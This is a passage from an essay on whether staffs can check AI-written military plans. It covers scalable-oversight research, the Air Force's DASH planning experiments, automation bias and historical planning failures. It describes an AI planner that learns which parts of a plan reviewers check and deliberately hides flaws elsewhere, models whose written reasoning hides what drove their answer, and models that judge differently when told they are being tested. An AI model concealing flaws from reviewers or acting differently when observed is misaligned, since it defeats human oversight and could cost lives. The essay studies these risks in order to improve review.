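*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the faulty step. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They then split and argue about that claim in the same way until a person can judge what remains. If the prover can't identify a mistaken probability, the estimator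 wins.

In the landing example, the estimator would give each of the 500 claims a 99.5 percent chance of being true. A planner that knew no better than anyone else where the fault was could not show that any particular figure was too low, so its argument would fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

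The drawback is more false rejections. An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The 500 claims fail this test badly. The claim that at least 24 of the 30 tankers can fly is much more stable. If each tanker is fit to fly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least 24 can fly on 97.4 percent of days. If each is really fit 89.5 percent of the time, that falls to 96.7 percent. A planner that has to argue this way would have good reason to include spare tankers and a second pier. It would also lose some arguments for sound plans that leave no room for error, which are sometimes the only plans a coalition has.

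An earlier version of the paper's main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, then joined the paper as authors.

Prover-estimator debate still needs one honest participant to protect the judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by resetting the AI system between questions, which nobody can do to a human general. The overseer saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, restores the copy and asks another. The system has no record of the other questions when it answers each one, so it can't adjust its answers as the questioning goes on. The overseer then checks a random sample of the answers against a trusted source, such as a person or a database.

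This works only if a few wrong answers could not change the conclusion. Suppose the claim that the port can handle the coalition's cargo depends on 10,000 cargo records, and would be false only if more than 5 percent of them were wrong. If the claim is false, a random sample of 59 records has less than a 5 percent chance of containing no errors, and this would still be true if there were a million records in total. In a test on images of digits, the overseer needed about 76 queries to check calculations that involved as many as 67 million queries.

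The conclusion that the landing will succeed lacks this property, because one wrong answer about the cranes can reverse it. The method also requires someone to write out the whole calculation formally, and its guarantee fails if the AI system can keep notes somewhere the overseer does not rewind. The method therefore suits a plan's logistics better than the plan as a whole.

### Chains of overseers

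A staff may have no system that is both trustworthy and strong enough to check the planner. It could start with a weaker one that it trusts and work upwards. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often this would work, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer that scores the same at a particular game as the system it oversees has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. If it scores 400 points lower, its chance is only 9 percent.

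Every link in a chain has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the planner is 400 points stronger than the trusted system in general ability, and neither role has an advantage in the game. A direct check succeeds 9 percent of the time. Adding one system halfway between them creates a two-link chain, in which each link succeeds 24 percent of the time and the whole chain only 6 percent. But if the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game, the direct check succeeds 50 percent of the time and the two-link chain 58 percent. Adding more links lowers that figure. A chain therefore helps only when overseeing is already easier than planning.

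Engels and colleagues measured how models of different strengths performed in four games, and used the results to estimate the chance of overseeing a system whose general score is 400 points higher:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
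| Wargames | Keep control of an AI system in a role-play | 9.4% |

Despite its name, the last game is a role-play about a fictional AI company, narrated by a language model, and it involves no armed forces or military plans. So the 9.4 percent figure is not an estimate of how often one AI system could catch another's mistakes in a war plan.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to reviewing a plan, since the overseer looks for a flaw in finished work. But the other model put the flaw there on purpose, and most flaws in plans are accidents. The estimate for debate also depends on both debaters trying to win. Engels and colleagues did not test whether they might instead cooperate against the judge. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

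### Checkers that make the planner's mistakes

Adding critics helps much less if they all miss the same flaws. Suppose each of three critics misses 20 percent of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 percent of flaws get past all three. Now suppose 10 percent of flaws are invisible to all three, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated books about ports, and their other misses are independent. Each critic still misses 20 percent, but about 10 percent of flaws now get past all three, and adding a hundred more critics with the same gap would barely lower that figure.

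Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems can make the same mistakes. Their argument is economic, and they do not measure how many mistakes real systems share.

There is some direct evidence that models favor their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A staff should therefore not ask the AI planner whether its landing plan is better than the one the officers wrote. A critic built on the same model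 may be little better, even with a different name and instructions.

Using models from different developers should help. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, seven AI judges from several models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent by discussing a debate, while panels of copies of one model became slightly worse. But models from different developers can also lean the same way. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found this with 20 models from 13 developers.

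Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. He also ran every scenario with and without a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Across 12,800 judgements, the sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models with it.

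The experiment means that a staff could choose a critic because it gave weight to civilians in an announced test, then find that it gives most weight to winning in actual use. The experiment does not show that any model was trying to deceive anyone. Chupilkin recommends comparing results with and without the announcement. For the landing, the staff could give the critic the same plan both ways and see whether its list of flaws changes.

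A staff can also test its critics by planting errors. Leike describes deliberately making a model's answers worse to see whether human evaluators notice. A retired logistician could put 40 mistakes into old plans, such as a ship too deep for its berth or a tanker scheduled in two places at once, and the staff could record which critics find which mistakes. If two critics miss the same eight, the second has found no planted mistake that the first missed. The test covers only the kinds of mistake the logistician thought to plant.

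## When machines write plans faster than staffs can read them

Even a staff with good critics can examine only so many plans, and an AI planner can write far more. In a US Air Force experiment in July 2025, people took about five minutes to write each option for a strike, while AI tools took less than a second. If checking an option takes a person one minute, that is about five times faster than writing one, much as Leike would expect, but the tools write another 75 options in that minute.

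### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams from private companies and the Air Force spent about two weeks building AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

DASH-1 covered the choice of what to do about a target or other object. Crews worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, according to the Air Force's initial analysis, the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and tripled the number of valid solutions. Machine errors were about as common as human ones. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the crews used the tools only in the second scenario.

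The task in DASH-2 was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced 3 options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced 10 in about 8 seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times the human rate. Some of the machine options would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a day of cloud and bad weather. A reviewer who doesn't know that cloud can blind such a sensor would miss the error.

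Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At least two-thirds of its invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause.

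In DASH-3, held in September, people and AI tools were asked for whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, routes, fuel and timing. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Deb Henley, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent.

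Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most human participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. The participants had an hour and were deliberately put under stress. One had only two years' training. People and machines received the same background documents, about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts. The data were unclassified approximations of what battle managers normally use. The company with the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

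The comparison is therefore between the best of several tools, given carefully prepared inputs, and people working outside their normal jobs. Ohlund also said that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Who decided what was viable

Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the options. Henley gives the two percentages without naming the judges, describing their scoring rules or saying how many options they scored. Neither account says whether the judges knew which options came from a machine.

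In its request for proposals, which BidNet Direct published, the Air Force said it would assess the software on the speed and correctness of decisions, completeness and user experience, but it did not define what makes a course of action correct. It also expected the tools to generate more courses of action than people could make sense of by hand.

A 2026 follow-up linked tools for all three tasks. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Air Force and Space Force members served as "expert evaluators" who tested the tools' logic and gave feedback to developers sitting directly behind them. If similar people scored DASH-3, they had relevant knowledge but were also helping to improve the tools they were scoring.

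The DASH-3 test may also have been lenient on the kind of error that DASH-2 exposed, so a tool could score 97 percent and still choose infrared weapons on cloudy days. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay.

### What it costs to read everything

Reading 6,000 options at one minute each takes 100 staff-hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. To keep pace with a single company's tool, a staff would need 100 people reading continuously.

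Reading them all would not remove every flaw. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of flawed options and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has published real ones, but they show how much depends on the planner:

| | 70% sound at the start | 97% sound at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Sound options approved | 3,990 | 5,529 |
| Flawed options approved | 540 | 54 |
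| Flawed share of approved options | 11.9% | 1.0% |
| Sound options rejected | 210 | 291 |

With the weaker planner, a commander who picked three approved options at random for three strikes would have nearly a one in three chance of getting at least one that was flawed. With the stronger planner, the review lowers the share of flawed options from 3 percent to 1 percent, but 70 percent of the rejected options are sound.

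Hurrying the review saves time but removes most of its benefit. If the reviewer spends ten seconds on each option and catches only 30 percent of the flaws, the work takes 17 hours instead of 100, but 24 percent of the weaker planner's approved options are still flawed, compared with 30 percent before review.

But a commander who needs one workable option does not have to read all 6,000. At the first set of rates, a reviewer working through the weaker planner's options in random order would approve one after reading 1.3 on average. The rest are useful only if something can pick out the better ones. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools in DASH-2 ranked their own options by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

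If a battle manager reads only the top ten of 300 ranked options, the software has already rejected the other 290 without anyone seeing them. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a similar "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the computer makes and ranks the recommendations and the person makes only some final decisions. The reviewer can still prevent a false approval by rejecting all ten options, but cannot correct a false rejection because the software never shows them the sound option.

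### Deference to machine advice

These calculations assume that the reviewer stays alert, but people may check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Researchers call relying too much on a machine "automation bias" and rejecting its good advice "algorithm aversion".

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI system then offered an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

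On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Those percentages are out of a total that includes trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

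They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, yet their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice. If they counted all of those, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer.

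The participants were members of the public under 26, not policy staff, and identifying an aircraft from three visible features is much simpler than judging a plan. They also gave their own answer before hearing the machine's. Someone reviewing an AI plan usually sees the machine's answer first, and a civilian may have no answer of their own to compare it with. Deference to the machine could therefore be stronger in plan review than in this experiment.

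The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory it often would be, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A staff that hears a plan is "97 percent viable" may likewise become less cautious, even if the figure comes from a different kind of problem.

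Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation that varies. If a reviewer gets so used to the stronger planner's sound options that they catch only 20 percent of flaws instead of 70 percent, about 2.5 percent of the approved options would be flawed. That is still far below the 11.9 percent for an alert reviewer using the weaker planner, so a staff should not choose a worse planner to keep its reviewers alert. But with no review the figure would be 3 percent, so the 100 hours of reading would have lowered it by only about half a percentage point.

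The DASH participants grew more trusting as they used the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. That was reasonable for an experienced user who meant to finish the other 20 percent herself, which a civilian reviewer could not do. Some of the DASH-2 tools also explained their rankings, which gave battle managers more confidence. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

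Too little trust in a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down the plane.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The paper also cites a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day from *Project Maven*, a book on the Maven targeting system.

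These figures are for target lists, so they don't measure how well anyone checks a plan. Target lists are also easier than plans to divide among reviewers, but automation tends to reduce the number of people available. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked for 24 hours without a break, they would have about 29 minutes for each target. With 5,000 targets, they would have less than six. Their other work would reduce that time further.

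Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their concern is justified when one approval covers more options than anyone has read.

### Screening and sampling

A staff can have a program reject options before anyone reads them. A specialist needs only a few minutes to write a rule against using infrared weapons in cloud, and a computer can apply it to 6,000 options almost at once. Suppose one such rule removes 1,200 of the weaker planner's 1,800 flawed options. The original reviewer then has 4,800 to read, and only 4.3 percent of the approved options are flawed instead of 11.9 percent. But the reviewer may catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws, because the rule removes the ones that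 are easiest to describe. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of them, 8.3 percent of the approved options are flawed.

Some requirements are too loose for a simple rule. To test whether language models respect the laws of war, Li and colleagues had three experts in military law break broad principles into checklists. Another language model then applied the checklists to each course of action. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, also uses criteria written by experts and gives no credit for fluent prose. Its score weights errors by severity and includes a veto. Without a veto, an option that met 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria would score 95 percent even if the one it failed was having enough fuel to reach the target. Using a language model to screen options brings back the problem of AI checkers sharing the planner's blind spots.

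Checking the components that options share can save more work. A tool might produce 300 options for a strike by combining one of 5 bombers with one of 5 jamming aircraft, one of 4 tankers and one of 3 satellites. A reviewer who finds that one bomber can't reach the target rules out 60 options at once. The reviewer has only 17 components to check, plus 107 pairs that might not work together, such as a bomber that can't refuel from a particular tanker. Problems that arise only when three or four components are combined would still need a separate check.

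Sampling takes less work still, but it answers a different question. Reading 300 of the 6,000 options takes five hours and gives an estimate of how many are flawed. The staff has to correct for the reviewer's own errors. If the reviewer rejects a share r of the sample, the flawed share f is

f = (r − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05)

for a reviewer who catches 70 percent of flawed options and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones. A rejection rate of 24.5 percent means that about 30 percent of the options are flawed, and a rate of 7 percent means that about 3 percent are. The staff can learn its reviewer's rates by planting errors, as it would with an AI critic.

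Random sampling is a good way to find common mistakes. If a fifth of the options have the same flaw, a random sample of 50 will contain about ten of them. But if the flaw involves infrared sensors, a reviewer who knows nothing about them could read all ten without noticing it, so a specialist should read at least part of the sample. The staff should also sample the options that the software rejected, which is the only way to learn whether it is discarding sound ones.

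The result for the batch cannot be assumed to hold for the option the commander picks. A planner's top-scoring option may rank first because of a scoring mistake, so somebody still has to read that option in full.

### Reviewing the planner in advance

If nobody can read the options as they appear, the staff can test the planner beforehand. A staff that examines 299 independent options and finds no flaws can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the planner's options are flawed, provided its examiners miss nothing. At an hour per option, two specialists could finish in just under four weeks. But 299 options for the same 20 problems would be much weaker evidence, because a mistake about one problem can appear in every option for it.

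The time for such tests is shrinking. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Two specialists would need nearly all of that time to run one set of tests, and the next version would need another set. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not expanded its testing capacity to match, and that users will stop trusting models if nobody has worked out how they fail.

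The Air Force intends to move tools that perform well in DASH to classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). There they would process real weapons data, which may be messier than spreadsheets that a company has spent days preparing. The tools therefore need a second test on the new network before anyone relies on their DASH scores.

Civilian officials can help with this kind of review by approving limits that apply to every option. A defence secretary who will never see 6,000 options for attacking a radar can still rule out any strike within 500 metres of a hospital, and a program can enforce that rule. An order to keep civilian harm "proportionate" leaves much more to the planner or to the officer who chooses among the options.

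### Plans that can wait

Officers in DASH choose among options for problems that last minutes or hours. The war plans that reach civilian leaders are much longer and far fewer. Reading a 2,000-page plan at three minutes a page takes 100 hours, as long as skimming 6,000 tactical options at a minute each. Ten people could split the reading and finish in little more than a working day. In a review lasting months, that leaves most of the time for examining assumptions, running wargames and consulting outside experts.

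For such plans, revision is the greater danger. If an AI planner can rewrite the landing plan overnight, a staff that has spent a month on the old version may have to start again. A list of changes helps only partly, because changing one part of a plan affects others. The staff can set a date after which it accepts no new versions except to correct a serious flaw. It can also limit the planner to a few courses of action, though the staff should still ask how the planner chose them.

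Slower approval does little harm when a plan may sit unused for years, but in a crisis it takes time away from the operation. If enemy reinforcements will reach the island in 20 days, a three-day review leaves 17 for the landing. The staff can save time by approving a plan and its branches in peacetime and checking only what has changed.

The planner may then offer a better plan on the morning of the decision. Suppose the old plan, which the staff has examined thoroughly, has a 60 percent chance of success. The new one has a 75 percent chance if it is sound, but only 20 percent if it has a serious flaw. The new plan is more likely to succeed only if the chance that it is sound is above about 73 percent. The leader can't infer that chance from a 97 percent score on tactical options, because writing a war plan is a different kind of work. If the staff has no comparable record for the planner's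 war plans and no time to read the new one, the leader has good reason to keep the old plan.

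## Dependencies that no reviewer sees

Even a plan that a staff has examined for months can rest on a condition that nobody has noticed. A hidden dependency is a condition that a plan needs in order to work but that appears neither in its text nor in its list of assumptions. Reviewers do sometimes find them, as Dewar and colleagues did when they found eight unstated assumptions in the Army's concept. What it takes to find one depends on why everyone missed it:

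| Why reviewers miss the condition | Example from the island landing | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | Only the port's own operators can work its cranes, and they may flee | Skill: anyone who has run a port would ask who works the cranes |
| It lies between two sound plans | Another operation counts on the same tankers in the same week | Access to both plans |
| Planner and reviewer share a faulty model | Both use a chart drawn before the harbour silted up | Testing the model against new depth measurements |
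| The person who knows is out of reach | An exiled harbour pilot knows that the cranes draw their power from the capital | Access to people, which secrecy often prevents |
| The planner conceals it | The planner knows of a nightly gap in fighter cover and leaves it out | Tests that the planner cannot predict |
| Nobody could know it | An earthquake cracks the tankers' runway on day 2 | Nothing, though spare capacity helps |

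More time helps only if the staff spends it on consulting, comparing and testing. Rereading the plan would reveal almost none of these conditions.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles trained and equipped by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them in three days. Senior reviewers, including President John F. Kennedy, had believed that the men could fight on as guerrillas if the landing failed, which was reasonable for an earlier version of the plan.

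The earlier version put the landing near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine in charge of the military planning, says in a CIA record of the operation that his staff chose the site after studying the whole coast for four months. Trinidad lay next to the Escambray Mountains, where between 600 and 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting Castro. If the exiles could not hold the beach, they could retreat into the mountains, where tanks and artillery could not follow.

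The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, evaluated this plan in early February and gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". They described the retreat to the guerrillas as part of the concept. They advised against bringing the guerrillas down to the beach, so that they could hold their own areas as a base for the exiles to fall back on. Kennedy discussed the evaluation with his advisers on 8 February and concentrated on this option, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*.

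On 11 March Kennedy rejected Trinidad as too "spectacular". He wanted a quieter landing, preferably at night, that the United States could plausibly deny having organised. The State Department also wanted the exiles to capture an airfield that could handle B-26 bombers, so that air attacks would seem to come from inside Cuba. Trinidad's airstrip was too short for B-26s. Hawkins's staff had about three days to find alternatives and produced map sketches and brief notes. They concluded that the only suitable airfields the exiles could hope to hold were in the eastern Zapata area, by the Bay of Pigs.

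The new beachhead was a strip of dry land about 40 miles long and 3 to 6 miles wide. Soldiers could not cross the swamp behind it on foot, which would force Castro's army to attack along a few roads but would also trap the exiles. Hazlitt's *One of the Most Ridiculous Things That Has Ever Occurred* puts the Escambray mountains at least fifty miles away, across difficult country full of Castro's troops. It quotes Richard Bissell, the CIA official who ran the project, as admitting that people had "rather lightheartedly assumed" that the exiles could still get there.

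After the defeat, Kennedy appointed an inquiry, the Cuba Study Group (1961). General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told it that the exiles could have become guerrillas in the swamp, gone to the Escambray or withdrawn by sea. The Chiefs had not specifically studied whether the exiles could become guerrillas. Lemnitzer had relied on the CIA and his own staff, who told him that guerrillas had used the Zapata area for over a century. One questioner asked where the men would have found food and water. When another said that the option had never really existed, Lemnitzer answered, "Then we were badly misinformed."

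Better information was available. In June the Joint Staff, which works for the Chiefs, listed the parts of Cuba that might support guerrillas if Castro fell and his followers retreated to the hills. It estimated that the Escambray could support 2,000 and the Sierra Maestra, in the east, 5,000. Zapata was not on the list. The staff noted that guerrillas had used the area in the past, but not extensively, because it was hard to get out of.

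The exiles were also unprepared for guerrilla war. The original 375 or so, including all the officers, had trained for it for more than 13 weeks, but in November 1960 the CIA switched to training for a conventional assault, and most of the men joined after that. CIA's *What Briefing, If Any, Was Given the Brigade* says that classes on switching to guerrilla war covered other parts of Cuba but left out Zapata for security reasons. Just before sailing, the commander and two senior officers heard a plan for retreating deeper into the Zapata area, but it did not mention the Escambray. To avoid defeatist talk, the planners had agreed to tell nobody below battalion commander about such plans. The exiles' key officers said openly that a beaten landing force would find it extremely hard to switch to guerrilla war.

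The exiles were defeated because they ran out of ammunition after Castro's aircraft sank one supply ship and drove another aground, not because the fallback was missing. But belief in the fallback helped get the plan approved. Kennedy told the inquiry that it had greatly influenced his thinking, and the Cuba Study Group found that it had made senior officials think a sudden disaster very unlikely. These accounts deserve some caution, because everyone involved had a reason to blame bad information. The group's four members included Kennedy's brother, CIA director Allen Dulles and one of the Joint Chiefs. Dulles also argued that many guerrillas in the Second World War had learned on the job. Still, all four agreed that the fallback had not been available in the situation that developed, and a later CIA study lists it among the assumptions that "proved disastrously mistaken".

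The reviewers lacked a complete plan and time to read it. Officials handed out papers at the start of meetings and collected them at the end. The Chiefs looked at parts of the Zapata plan on four occasions, and the final version reached them two days before the landing. More skill would not have helped much, since Lemnitzer had already been a planner for the Allied invasion of North Africa, according to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

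A civilian could have found this flaw with a map. Hawkins later listed nine advantages of Trinidad, including the mountains, the guerrillas in them, and a sympathetic town of 18,000 people. Anyone who checked whether Zapata had each of these advantages too would have seen that the fallback was gone. So when an AI planner revises a plan overnight, the staff should check which of the reasons for approving the old version still hold.

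Decision-makers can miss even written advice. The Chiefs told McNamara in writing that none of the alternatives was as good as Trinidad, but the inquiry found that he had the impression they preferred Zapata.

### Nifty Nugget

The Bay of Pigs plan lost something it needed. A plan can also fail because of another plan that is sound by itself, and the mobilisation exercise Nifty Nugget showed how badly a set of plans can fit together.

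The exercise, held in autumn 1978, simulated a war in Europe. *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, describes it as a 21-day test for headquarters staffs and leaders, with no troops involved. A civilian agency ran a parallel exercise. According to USTRANSCOM, the command that now manages US military transport, analysts calculated that a real war would have brought 400,000 casualties and that between 200,000 and 500,000 trained combat troops would not have arrived on time.

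According to USTRANSCOM's history, the exercise exposed "great gaps in understanding" between military and civilian participants, and mobilisation and deployment plans fell apart. In 1979 the Joint Chiefs created an agency to act as a single manager for deployment, which suggests that nobody had been responsible for making the plans fit together. That is a broader problem than two plans claiming the same ship or aircraft, and the evidence does not show that any such double claim occurred. The new agency had many successes but in the end could not handle the job.

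Two plans can double-count the same tankers. The island landing needs 24 of the coalition's 30 tankers. Suppose a separate plan to reinforce another ally needs 12. Each plan is feasible alone, but together they need 36 tankers, and a reviewer who sees only one plan will find nothing wrong.

A civilian office that sees every command's plans is well placed to find such conflicts. With 20 plans there are 190 pairs to compare, but a program can instead add up the demand for tankers on each day. This works only for resources that the plans list under the same name. It would miss a reservist who is due to drive an army fuel truck but is also needed as a railway signaller for the army's trains. An exercise is more likely to reveal that problem, because the army and the railway will both try to use the same person.

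Nifty Nugget was useful because it went badly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* credits it with draft registration, more attention to airlift and sealift, and mobilisation exercises scheduled every two years, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran also pushed the government to act. Military Times' *What is Nifty Nugget* (2025) quotes the researcher Katherine Kuzminski as saying that the headline in 1978 was total failure, but "as an exercise, it was not a failure". The exercises evidently lapsed, because the same article reports that a new US defence act revives them, which Kuzminski had urged senators and Senate staff to do.

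### What an AI planner changes

An AI planner can depend on a pattern it has never stated. Suppose it learned from records of hundreds of exercises in which enemy patrol boats returned to harbour at dusk, but only because the training range closed at night. The planner schedules a landing for dusk, and the plan never mentions patrol boats. A human planner could make the same mistake, but would probably remember the exercises if someone asked why the landing had to be at dusk.

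The staff can look for such patterns by running the planner again with one fact changed, for example that the patrol boats now stay out all night. If the landing moves to another hour, the staff has found a condition missing from the plan. If the landing stays at dusk, either its timing depends on something else or the planner did not use the new information. A program could change hundreds of facts this way overnight, but someone still has to think of including the patrol boats.

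Asking the planner for its reasons is less reliable. For several years, researchers have tested whether the reasoning that language models write down reflects how they reach their answers. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, and models often change their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. This reasoning tends to be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Planning a landing may be that hard, but a planner could still leave out the factor that made it choose one option over another.

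A mismatch between a plan's stated reason and its real cause matters less when the staff can check the stated reason independently. Suppose a plan leaves the port alone until day 6, and the stated reason is that a feint will draw the enemy's demolition teams away from the cranes. If intelligence officers confirm that the teams would follow the feint, that is a good reason to wait, even if the delay came from training that rewarded late attacks. The real cause becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the demolition teams leave early, a planner that timed the attack to protect the cranes will bring it forward, but one that delayed because of its training will not.

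Flaws would be harder to catch if a planner had aims of its own and inserted them deliberately. A staff with time to check one-fifth of a plan's details has a 20 percent chance of finding a single accidental flaw. If the planner has learned which fifth the staff usually checks, it can put the flaw somewhere else, and the chance falls to zero. The staff can restore the 20 percent by choosing at random what to check after it receives the plan. Over ten plans, each with one such flaw, it would have an 89 percent chance of catching at least one, which might be enough to expose the planner. But a coalition lands on the island only once, and the first flawed plan still has an 80 percent chance of getting through. The planner could also hide the flaw in an argument so long that nobody can find the faulty step.

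### Whether such flaws defeat every reviewer

No plan can list everything it needs, and a reviewer can't check a condition that nobody has thought of, so no review can prove that a war plan is sound. But the cases do not support the conclusion that review is hopeless.

In the Bay of Pigs, the facts that ruled out the fallback were on maps, in training schedules and known to the exiles' officers. The reviewers missed them because of how the review worked. Truly unknowable conditions, such as the earthquake, are hidden from planners and reviewers alike. They are a reason to keep reserves, but they aren't evidence about whether checking a plan is easier than making one.

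The pessimists are closest to being right about deliberate concealment. A planner that understands the war and its reviewers better than the reviewers do can hide a flaw where they are least likely to look. If the coalition will use a plan only once, reading it more carefully may achieve very little. The staff then needs protection that works even if they never find the flaw.

### Limiting the damage

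The coalition can commit its forces in stages. It might land the first 4,000 troops but keep the other 11,000 in their home ports until engineers report that the captured port's cranes are lifting cargo. If something unforeseen stops the cranes, 4,000 troops are in danger instead of 15,000, and they can get supplies over the beaches. But staging delays the main force. If the voyage takes four days and the port falls on day 3, the main force arrives on day 7 instead of day 5, and the enemy has two more days to attack a small force. A coalition that always staged its forces would also have to reject some good plans that work only if everyone arrives at once.

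Stages also create pressure to continue. In March 1961 the exiles were going to have to leave Guatemala soon, and disbanding them would have looked like abandoning the fight against Castro. The Cuba Study Group thought this influenced many officials who approved such a marginal operation. A staff should therefore work out in advance how to stop after each stage, including what to do with the troops.

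Reversible steps make stopping possible only up to a point. Kennedy kept the right to cancel the landing until noon on 16 April, and the CIA had arranged to divert the ships to New Orleans or Puerto Rico. At about 9:30 that evening, the White House cancelled a part of the plan that the landing depended on, the next morning's air strikes on Castro's remaining aircraft. Hawkins writes that if he had known a few hours earlier, he would have strongly urged turning the ships back without landing anyone. By then they were too close to the beach.

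One safeguard would be to forbid changes to any essential part of a plan after the last moment for turning back. This would occasionally prevent a good late correction. Keeping the turning-back point as late as possible also has a drawback, because ships that wait offshore give the enemy time to see them.

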